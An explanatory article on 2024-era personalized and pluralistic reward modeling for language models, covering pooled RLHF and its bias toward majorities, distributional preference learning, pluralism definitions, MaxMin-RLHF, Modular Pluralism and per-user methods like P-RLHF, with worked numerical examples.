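# Personalized and pluralistic reward modeling in 2024

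## Why did researchers want to replace a single reward for everyone?

Personalized and pluralistic reward modeling trains language models on human preferences when the people who supply those preferences disagree. Developers usually train a chatbot in part on choices that annotators make between two candidate answers. The standard procedure pools all these choices and learns one score for each answer, the same for every user. In 2024, several research groups objected to this pooling and tried to replace the shared score. Some developed methods for one system to serve groups that disagree, such as MaxMin-RLHF and Modular Pluralism. Others developed methods for learning each individual's preferences, including P-RLHF, PAL and variational preference learning.

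### What the pooled reward records

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, set it out in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then collect preference pairs, in which an annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses and marks the better one, and on these pairs they train a reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices:

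$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a wider gap brings the choice closer to certainty. In the last step the developers adjust the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, so as to maximize

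$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the fine-tuned model $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ of the first step, and the weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits this formula directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the same assumption about annotators, so the argument below also applies to it.

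Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer response A and 20% always prefer response B. In the pooled data, A wins 80% of the time. The reward model fits this when $\sigma$ of the reward gap equals 0.8, which makes the gap ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The model has then learned a preference for A that holds 80% of the time, which no annotator has.

If the policy starts training at even odds between A and B, the formula multiplies the odds in favor of A by $4^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ = 1, the odds become 4 to 1, which matches the vote split. With $\beta$ = 0.5, they become 16 to 1, so the policy gives A about 94% of the time. With $\beta$ = 0.1, they exceed a million to one.

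Li and colleagues proved that, for any pair of responses in the training data, the preference the pooled reward implies for a response equals the share of annotators who chose it, which is 80% in the example. Their heading for this lemma says the pooled reward "is equivalent to majority voting", which is loose, because a majority vote would have recorded 100%. The optimization afterwards exaggerates the vote shares whenever $\beta$ is below 1. A companion lemma shows that the pooled estimate has a larger error for the minority. The majority here prefers A with probability 1 and the pooled estimate is 0.8, an error of 0.2. The minority prefers A with probability 0, so the error is 0.8, and it would grow to 0.9 if the majority grew to 90%.

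The lemma assumes that a reward model can give any response any score, but a real one has to generalize, often from a single vote per prompt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran the whole procedure with simulated annotators on everyday dilemmas whose two answers express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. To simulate a 75/25 split, they gave a random quarter of the training questions the minority's label. The reward models still scored the majority's answer higher on most questions, including ones they had never seen. Under the weakest KL penalty, the trained Llama-3.1 models favored the majority's side on 93% of held-out questions, compared with 92% when the annotators were unanimous and 70% when they were split 55/45. That penalty was extremely weak (equivalent to $\beta$ = 0.001 above), and under the strongest one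 the figures for all three populations were between 47% and 58%. The collapse therefore depends on how hard the developer optimizes, but a trained model can favor the majority's side as often as if the dissenting quarter had agreed with it.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, called the extreme case "preference collapse" and traced it to the KL penalty. They proposed a different penalty meant to make the policy match the preference shares. This would correct the exaggeration but do little for a user who wants B, who would get it at random one time in five because the policy has no information about who is asking.

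### Hidden context

Some researchers had tried to avoid pooling before 2024. In jury learning (2022), Gordon and colleagues modeled each annotator's judgments separately so that a developer could decide whose judgments should count. In personalized soups (2023), Jang and colleagues trained separate models for different dimensions of preference and merged them to suit a user's choices. Li and colleagues objected that such methods need a list of dimensions fixed in advance and often a separate model for each.

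*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gave the most detailed analysis of what goes wrong with a single reward. It used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, or plain error. In one example, a chatbot that helps students with college admissions learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but students who need the grant may not learn how they could afford college.

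Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers a high-income student's benefit by 1 unit and raises a low-income student's by 20. If 80% of students are high-income, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2, yet the answer that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons. Comparisons record which answer someone prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context acts like well-behaved noise, distributed the same way for every response. Strong preferences held by a minority break that condition. The researchers also warned that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

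Their main theorem shows that Bradley-Terry training instead ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. This agrees with the majority when there are only two responses, but may not when there are three. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A beats each rival with 60% of the vote, so its average is 0.6. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 0.7 and it gets the highest reward. This is another reason "majority voting" is a poor name for pooling. In voting theory terms, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, Borda count can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head.

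Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% pretend to rank C above B, B's average drops to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. The theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly from a fixed list of responses. Real training meets neither condition, so the theorem is a safer guide to a general tendency of RLHF than to the behavior of any particular reward model.

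As a remedy, the three authors proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities over a grid of values. A wide range signals that an unobserved factor is making annotators disagree. For a whole dataset, they computed $r^2$, the fraction of variation in the scores that the responses themselves explain. They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, and withheld from the model which half each comparison came from. With the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 on the two combined.

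They also tested the ranges on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. The version with probabilities over a grid did so for 13% when they used the low end of each range as the score, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. However, the conflict in this dataset was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people. The method also detects that people disagree about a response without identifying who wants what. Avoiding contested responses is sensible when people disagree about harm, but when they disagree about taste, it would steer everyone toward answers that nobody minds.

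### A vocabulary for pluralism

In February 2024, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three answers to what a model should do if one reward cannot fit everybody. Earlier work had tended to conflate them.

Overton pluralism means answering with the whole range of reasonable views on a question. An Overton-pluralistic model asked whether to move an aging parent into a care home would lay out the considerations on each side. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

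Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully adopts a particular value or perspective when asked. For example, it might work through a moral dilemma within one ethical framework. Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels for groups of people make stereotyping more likely.

Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as a chosen population does. If 30% of Japanese adults choose an answer, the model should choose it 30% of the time. This suits a researcher who wants to pilot a survey on simulated respondents. But such a model also repeats a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious target population.

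In the 80/20 case, an Overton-pluralistic model would present both A and B, a steerable one would give B to whoever asked for it, and a distributional one would give B one time in five. No model can do all three on the same prompt. Sorensen and colleagues did not claim that every application needs pluralism.

They paired these definitions with three kinds of benchmark. A multi-objective benchmark reports each goal separately, say helpfulness and harmlessness, so that no hidden weighting decides which model is best. A trade-off steerable benchmark measures whether a single model can shift between different weightings at the time of use. A jury-pluralistic benchmark models each member of a chosen jury separately and then combines their scores $j_1, \dots, j_n$ with an explicit welfare function:

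$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ expresses aversion to inequality. At $\alpha$ = 0 the formula is the utilitarian average, and at $\alpha$ = 1 it is the geometric mean. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the result approaches the score of the worst-off juror, which is the maximin rule that gave MaxMin-RLHF its name. Suppose four of five jurors give response A a 10 and the fifth gives it a 1, while all five give response B a 6. The average favors A, by 8.2 to 6. At $\alpha$ = 2, B wins by 6 to about 3.6, and under maximin it wins by 6 to 1. A developer using the formula has to choose $\alpha$ openly, whereas pooling builds in a choice that nobody has examined. The formula also requires scores that are comparable between people. Sorensen and colleagues conceded that reported values may not be, and pairwise comparisons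 cannot show whether they are because they don't record how strongly each person prefers a response.

### Does alignment narrow a model's answers?

In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues also compared models' multiple-choice answers with people's, before and after alignment, the fine-tuning, often including RLHF, that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The questions came from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality test. They measured the difference using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions of answers are identical. For US survey answers, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's LLaMA2 13B. For scale, the distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26, so both aligned models were about twice as far from Americans as the Japanese were. GPT-3 was an exception on the personality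 test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, though the researchers could not confirm that the two versions OpenAI then offered were the same model before and after alignment.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the loss of variety differently. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to LLaMA2 7B and its chat version, sampled five responses to each question, and had GPT-4 classify the stance of each response. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and did so consistently across samples. On a second set of open-ended questions, the content that appeared only in the base model's responses tended to be unhelpful. On this reading, alignment combines in one long response the variety that was previously spread across many. A multiple-choice survey cannot detect this change because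 it allows only one answer.

The objection is reasonable for public controversies but weaker for matters of taste, since one response cannot be both terse and exhaustive. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2026 benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues on which post-trained models still underrepresent the spread of human views on open subjective questions.

Newer models show the same narrowing. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets. The tuned version was further from the target distribution in 20 of the 21 comparisons, the exception being Llama on a synthetic task about random draws from an urn. On the opinion surveys, Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance, so not directly comparable with the earlier figures) rose from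 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. In *SimBench* (2025), base models came closest to human answers on the questions that divide people most, while instruction-tuned models showed the opposite pattern. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that the gap between base and tuned models has widened over successive generations of Qwen.

It is less clear that the pooled reward is to blame. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports measurements of a Tulu model, built on Llama 3.1 70B, at different points in its training. About half the spread of its survey answers disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference pairs were used, and preference optimization then restored a little. The 2024 test did not measure the effect of each training stage separately, so it is hard to cite as evidence against RLHF in particular.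 The arithmetic of the 80/20 example still holds, and the experiments of Dierking and colleagues demonstrate it, but supervised fine-tuning did most of the narrowing in this Tulu model.

A model whose default answers are narrow can still contain information about what other people think. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models either to answer economic survey questions as individual respondents or to estimate directly how a population would answer. For a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, post-training raised the error (the share of probability placed on the wrong answers) from 0.274 to 0.427 on the first task but lowered it from 0.223 to 0.185 on the second. Prompting is a less reliable way to draw out this information. After Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on only one side's answers, the share of questions on which it would follow an instruction to take either side fell from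 88% to about 1%. Some further training on telling the two views apart raised the share to 95%, and the model mostly kept its trained default. *Spectrum Tuning* presents another remedy, which is to fine-tune models on many varied answers to the same task. The resulting models fit the target distributions at least as well as the base models in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

### The workshops

The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a workshop on the subject on 14 December 2024. The program of NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* lists nine organizers, including Maarten Sap, Amy Zhang and Mitchell Gordon. Gordon had led the work on jury learning and co-written the roadmap. The teams behind PAL and variational preference learning were among those presenting about forty papers. Melanie Mitchell, Michael Bernstein and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, gave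 keynotes. Stone (2025), in *NeurIPS Keynote*, gives Lazar's subject as "Philosophical Foundations for Pluralistic Alignment".

Kasirzadeh (2024) sharply criticized the field from inside the workshop. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* distinguished first-order choices, about which values to build in and how to measure them, from second-order choices, about who has the authority to make first-order choices and by what process. Kasirzadeh argued that developers who skip the second-order choices risk "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to diversity hides that a system still serves one set of values. An earlier talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, published that October, was blunter. In it, Kasirzadeh said that many of the projects were not based on any theory of value pluralism and that the researchers behind them seldom justified choosing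 one approach over another.

This criticism applies to most of the work described above. Somebody picked the annotators, decided that pairwise comparisons would represent their values, and either set $\alpha$ or used Borda count to aggregate the comparisons. A better reward model doesn't make those decisions more legitimate. Kasirzadeh proposed a "value card" to document such choices for each system. Kasirzadeh also rejected the idea that there is a single correct way to implement pluralism, which is a reason not to treat the roadmap's definitions as a complete list.

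ICML, another large machine learning conference, scheduled the second workshop for 11 July 2026 in Seoul. ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) lists Taylor Sorensen, the roadmap's first author, among the organizers and Kasirzadeh among the speakers. The organizers invited papers on methods, datasets, democratic processes, and what to do when a pluralistic system represents values that some cultural groups find offensive.

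## How can one system serve groups that disagree?

Developers who stop using a pooled reward still have to decide what one system should do when its users want opposite things. Two 2024 papers proposed different solutions. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains a single policy to serve whichever group is worst off. Modular Pluralism fine-tunes several smaller models, each on one community's writing, and gives their comments to a chatbot before it answers, without using a reward model.

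### The "impossibility" theorem

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began by measuring disagreement. Given a prompt and two responses, let $p_i$ be the distribution of group $i$'s choices between them. The "diversity" of two groups is the total variation distance between their distributions:

$$\mathrm{Diversity}(i,j) = \mathrm{TV}(p_i, p_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |p_i(z) - p_j(z)|$$

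The sum runs over the two possible choices. The distance is 0 if the groups choose alike, and 1 if one group always chooses A and the other always chooses B.

The theorem concerns a group $u$ that makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the annotators. It compares the policy that RLHF produces from pooled data with the best policy for $u$ alone, scoring both by $u$'s own reward minus the KL penalty. The difference between the two scores is the alignment gap, and the theorem gives it a minimum size:

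$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

$\epsilon$ measures how far group $u$ is from the others. It is the distance between $u$ and some other group, minus the largest distance between that other group and any third group. With only two groups, it is the distance between them. $D$ is an upper bound on the size of the features from which the reward model computes its scores, and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix. $L$ is one divided by the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response. The guaranteed gap is larger for groups with unusual preferences and for groups with few annotators.

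The proof in the appendix supports only a weaker bound. It shows that the gap is at least proportional to the square of the mismatch between the pooled reward and the group's own. By a lemma, that mismatch is at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)/4D$. The last line of the proof squares the denominator of this fraction but not the numerator, so the theorem should have $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$ where it has $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. For a 20% minority with $\epsilon$ = 0.5, that factor is 0.16 instead of 0.4. An earlier step seems to need $L^2$ as well. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but the bound is a poor guide to the actual size of the gap. A long response can have a tiny probability, which makes $L$ very large and the guaranteed gap close to zero.

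"Impossibility" is also a misleading name, because it suggests that some other method would succeed where a single reward fails. The theorem compares the pooled policy with a policy made for one group alone, and when groups want different things, no single policy can match every group's own optimum. MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single policy, so it too will usually fall short of each group's optimum. The theorem is therefore a reason to give groups separate models or to accept some compromise, but not a reason to choose one compromise over another. Chakraborty and colleagues chose theirs on ethical grounds, citing the egalitarian rule from social choice theory that a society should maximize the welfare of its worst-off members.

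### Training for the worst-off group

The method applies this rule, the maximin limit of the welfare function in Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap, to the usual RLHF objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

Developers rarely know which group an annotator belongs to, so the first stage has to infer the groups from the annotators' choices. The developer fixes the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their whole set of choices most probable, then refits each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with hidden categories.

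The second stage trains the policy in rounds. In each round, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy. It then updates the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average.

The first stage needs several choices from each user, labeled with the user's identity. Even then, two-way comparisons alone may not separate hidden groups, according to an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) cited in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. This is a reason to ask annotators for richer feedback, such as choices among three responses.

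### Who is worst off?

The second stage depends on comparing one group's reward with another's. Suppose two groups value three responses as in the first two rows of this table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (80% of users) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 (20% of users) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Weighted average | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 with 1 added | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
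| Lower of the two, after adding 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Maximizing the average reward picks A, the majority's favorite. Maximin picks C, which both groups find acceptable. If we add 1 to all of group 2's rewards, group 2 still prefers B to C and C to A by the same margins, but maximin picks A. Group 1's reward is now never higher than group 2's, whatever the policy does, so the algorithm trains only for group 1, the majority.

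Preference data cannot rule out this change. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward does not change them. Both versions of group 2's rewards fit the same choices equally well, and the data cannot show which zero point is right. The size of the unit is also uncertain, because Bradley-Terry training gives wider reward gaps to a group whose members choose more consistently, whether or not they care more about the outcome.

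*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) names two properties an aggregation rule can have. A rule has translation independence if adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its choice, and scale independence if multiplying them by a constant doesn't. The weighted average has translation independence, since adding 1 to group 2's rewards raises every response's average by 0.2. Nash welfare, the product of the groups' rewards, has only scale independence. It picks C in the example, but after the same addition A's product is 1, which is higher than C's 0.96. Maximin has neither property. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compared average, Nash and worst-off welfare and found that rewards are about equally hard to learn for all three, so the choice between them depends mainly on what a developer thinks is fair.

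Researchers usually respond by normalizing each group's rewards before comparing them. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, call this step particularly crucial for maximin, because a group whose rewards are lower for every response would otherwise determine the policy. Variational preference learning, a method for individual users, also rescales rewards. Some researchers subtract each group's lowest reward, which restores C in the example, but the result depends on which responses are on the list. Suppose the list also includes D, which is not a serious candidate. Group 1 values D at −5 and group 2 values it at 0. Subtracting the lowest reward now adds 5 to all of group 1's rewards and nothing to group 2's. Group 2 becomes the worst off, and maximin picks B.

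Wang and colleagues use a better-behaved correction:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y')/\beta)\big]$$

The subtracted term equals the highest score, reward minus KL penalty, that a policy trained for that group alone could reach. Maximin on the corrected rewards therefore minimizes the largest alignment gap, the same quantity as in the theorem. Any constant added to a group's rewards cancels out. The method still assumes that groups are equally well off when each has its ideal policy, and that a unit of reward means the same to all of them. This is a reasonable convention, but comparisons between responses could never confirm it.

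### How well did MaxMin-RLHF work?

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. But these groups hardly disagreed, because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so a short positive review satisfied both.

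The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the users. The users formed three pairs of groups, and the two groups in each pair followed opposite instructions. In the first pair, one group chose responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other chose responses that only a PhD student in the field could. The second pair differed over concise versus very informative responses, and the third over friendly versus unfriendly ones.

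A single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices poorly. When the two groups in the first pair were equal in size, it predicted 70.4% of the PhD group's choices on test data. This fell to 48.8%, worse than chance, when the other group outnumbered them 2 to 1, and to 42% at 10 to 1. Over the same range, its accuracy for the other group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

The researchers then trained policies and measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by a group's instruction, preferred the trained model's response to that of the original Tulu2-7B:

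| Simulated group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary level | 57.50% | 56.00% | 55.11% |
| PhD level | 60.00% | 51.97% | 45.08% |
| Concise | 54.50% | 53.73% | 53.96% |
| Informative | 56.00% | 54.00% | 45.98% |
| Friendly | 57.78% | 55.85% | 56.00% |
| Unfriendly | 55.56% | 52.62% | 45.00% |

The contrast with the 10:1 column is striking but probably not like for like, because the clustering run that Chakraborty and colleagues describe used 60 training users split evenly between two groups. The 1:1 column is therefore the closest baseline. MaxMin-RLHF beats it by 8 points for the PhD group and by 0.8 to 2.9 points for the other five. The test set had only 50 prompts, so the smaller leads could easily be chance. The clustering placed all 60 users correctly by the fourth iteration, but an even split doesn't test whether it can find a small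 minority, which is the case that motivates the method.

Oddly, one policy also beat the original model by both of two opposed standards. If the simulated groups were exact opposites, every win with one would be a loss with the other, and the two win rates would total about 100%. For the first pair, they total 117.5%. GPT-4 presumably favored some general quality under both instructions, so part of the measured gain has little to do with resolving disagreement.

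### Cheaper and newer methods

MaxMin-RLHF requires a lot of computation because it trains several reward models and then runs reinforcement learning on top of them. Wang and colleagues also report that competing objectives make the training unstable. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that part of the computational overhead is hard to avoid. The direct training loss it derives for a mixed population is accurate but uses only the data on which all types of annotator agree. Using the rest of the data without losing accuracy requires individual reward models, which must be trained and stored.

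MPO avoids the joint reinforcement learning stage. It starts from policies that developers have already trained for one objective each, for example with DPO, and multiplies their probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, and a short optimization finds the weights that solve the maximin problem on the corrected rewards. Multiplying the policies favors compromise responses. Suppose one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.01 and 0.29, and another swaps the figures for A and B. With equal weights, C rises from 29% to about 63%, because it is the only response to which neither policy gives a low probability. Averaging the two policies would leave it at 29%.

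Wang and colleagues compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF on three objectives (helpful, harmless and humorous) using Qwen 2.5-7B. With a weak KL penalty, the lowest win rate against the starting model was 46.3% for MPO and 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF, so each lost to that model on at least one objective. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 53.1% and 46.1%. Merging the three single-objective models with equal weights scored 50.0%, also ahead of MaxMin-RLHF. The MaxMin-RLHF baseline used three publicly available reward models, while MPO's policies learned from preference pairs, so the different inputs may explain part of the gap. MPO has to keep several policies in memory, and developers must recalculate the weights whenever they add an objective.

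Other methods change what "worst off" means. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that minimizes the training loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to a group's rewards does not affect it. But a group can have a high loss because its members choose inconsistently, which training cannot fix. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead scores each response relative to the rewards of its own preference group.

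In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give users different mixtures of responses depending on their group memberships, rather than applying the same policy to everyone. Their algorithm takes each user's group memberships as input, allows groups to overlap, and learns from one comparison per user. They measure each group's "distortion", which is the average benefit the group would get from its best fixed mixture divided by the benefit it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means that the group does as well as it would with that mixture.

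They tested the algorithm on comparisons generated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learns one mixture for the whole population and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. Training on the whole population therefore left the worst-served group further from its best mixture than random choice did. The proofs assume that everyone's benefits lie on the same scale from 0 to 1, so the comparison problem remains. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than writing a chatbot's answer.

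### Consulting community models

All of these methods have to weigh one group's satisfaction against another's at some point. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, in *Modular Pluralism* (2024), mostly avoid this by leaving the main model unchanged and adding other models when it answers. They fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, an open model, on text from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources, with one copy for news and one for social media in each case. Given a question, each of these community models writes a comment. The main model then uses the comments in one of three ways, matching the three kinds of pluralism in the roadmap:

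- For an Overton-pluralistic answer, it reads all six comments and summarizes them in one response.
- For a steerable answer, it selects the comment that best reflects the requested value or group, and answers on that basis.
- For a distributional answer, it works out the probability of each answer option six times, once after reading each comment, and the system averages the results. The weights might be the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

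The first two procedures need only the main model's text output, so they work with commercial chatbots that outsiders cannot retrain. The third also needs that model's answer probabilities.

On a dataset that lists the values relevant to various situations, the summaries covered 68.5% more of those values on average. On OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, the task was to predict a demographic group's most common answer. ChatGPT got 56.4% right with the community models and 53.1% without them. Merely prompting it to reflect diverse views lowered its score to 48.9%.

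The community models learn from news articles and Reddit posts, and what some people publish is a poor guide to how a community would like a chatbot to answer. Left, center and right are also positions in American politics, and the gains fit that pattern. On OpinionQA, the largest improvement was for groups defined by political party. On an international survey, the system improved the match with American answers by 25.8% and with Nigerian answers by only 9.3%. With the base version of LLaMA2 13B, the distance from Nigerian answers grew from 0.274 to 0.296.

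Developers can fill such a gap by adding another community model. When Feng and colleagues added one trained on descriptions of African cultural norms, the distance from Nigerian and Kenyan answers fell by 6.7% on average. But a single model for a continent is still a crude approximation, and developers have to notice that a community is missing before they can add it. Adding a community's model also doesn't guarantee that its comments will affect the response. Only 51.2% of comments were reflected anywhere in the final response, and a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. Each answer also requires running six extra models.

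*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains one small model to do the first of the three jobs unaided. The training data pairs social situations with lists of perspectives. An automatic matcher links the perspectives in each response one to one with those on the list. The reward is mostly the fraction of the list that the response covers, plus a smaller bonus for avoiding repetition. Without the bonus, the model learned to pad its answers.

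On their own test set, a trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.7 for coverage, against 39.2 for a version of Modular Pluralism that they rebuilt around a 14-billion-parameter main model. However, the test and training situations came from the same dataset, and a language model had written the original perspectives, which people then reviewed. On OP-Bench, another team's benchmark, the same model, a version of Qwen2.5, scored lower than Modular Pluralism (0.359 against 0.389). A Llama 3.2 model of the same size scored 0.424 after the same kind of training, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.428. One small model can therefore replace the ensemble, but how well it does depends on which model is trained. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.441, without special training, using only a prompt that asked for several perspectives.

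## How can a model learn what one person prefers?

A system built for groups still treats everyone in a group alike. Methods for individual users aim to give each person their own reward or policy. Training a separate model for each person would be expensive, and a single person rarely makes enough choices to train one. The 2024 methods therefore train one shared model on everyone's choices and add a small part that differs between users. They differ in what that part contains, what they need from a new user, and whether they produce a policy or only a reward model.

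| | Stored for each user | Needed from a new user | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | A user embedding, or weights on shared clusters | Nothing, or a written self-description | Policy |
| PAL | Weights on shared prototypes | A few comparisons, to fit the weights | Reward |
| Variational preference learning | A few labeled comparisons, which an encoder summarizes | A few comparisons, with no further training | Reward |

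A developer with a personal reward model still has to train a policy on it, or generate several responses and show the user the one with the highest score.

### A learned prefix for each user

P-RLHF, a method from Li and colleagues, gives each user an embedding and places it before the prompt. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers before processing it. The user embedding consists of several more lists of the same length (ten in the simulated experiments), so it works like invented words added to the start of the prompt. Training adjusts these numbers together with the language model. If users have also described themselves in writing, that text goes before the prompt too.

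Li and colleagues proposed two ways to build the embedding. In the individual version, user $i$'s embedding is $e_i = e_0 + o_i$, where $e_0$ is shared by all users and $o_i$ is a personal offset. In the cluster version, each user's embedding is a weighted mix of a few shared embeddings. With 1,500 users and 10 clusters, the developer stores 10 shared embeddings, plus 10 weights for each user, instead of 1,500 offsets. This saves memory and lets the model learn about a user from others with similar tastes, but it cannot represent a preference that no mix of the clusters produces.

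The method trains the policy directly with a modified form of DPO. For a comparison in which user $i$ preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, the ordinary DPO loss with embedding $e$ is

$$\ell(e) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, e)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x, e)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

It falls as the policy makes the chosen response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the starting model did. P-RLHF minimizes a weighted sum of two such losses:

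$$\alpha\,\ell(e_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(e_0)$$

The first term fits the comparison using the user's own embedding. The second fits the same comparison using only the shared part, so everybody's choices train $e_0$, as they would a pooled model. The policy uses $e_0$ as a generic embedding for new users, who therefore start with roughly what ordinary DPO would produce. A developer could presumably fit an offset for them later, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

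The first experiment used pairs of Reddit post summaries from the ten workers who had labeled the most pairs, but replaced their choices with simulated ones. Seven simulated workers always preferred the longer summary, and three always preferred the shorter. After training, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote long summaries for the seven but ended every response for the other three immediately, without writing anything.

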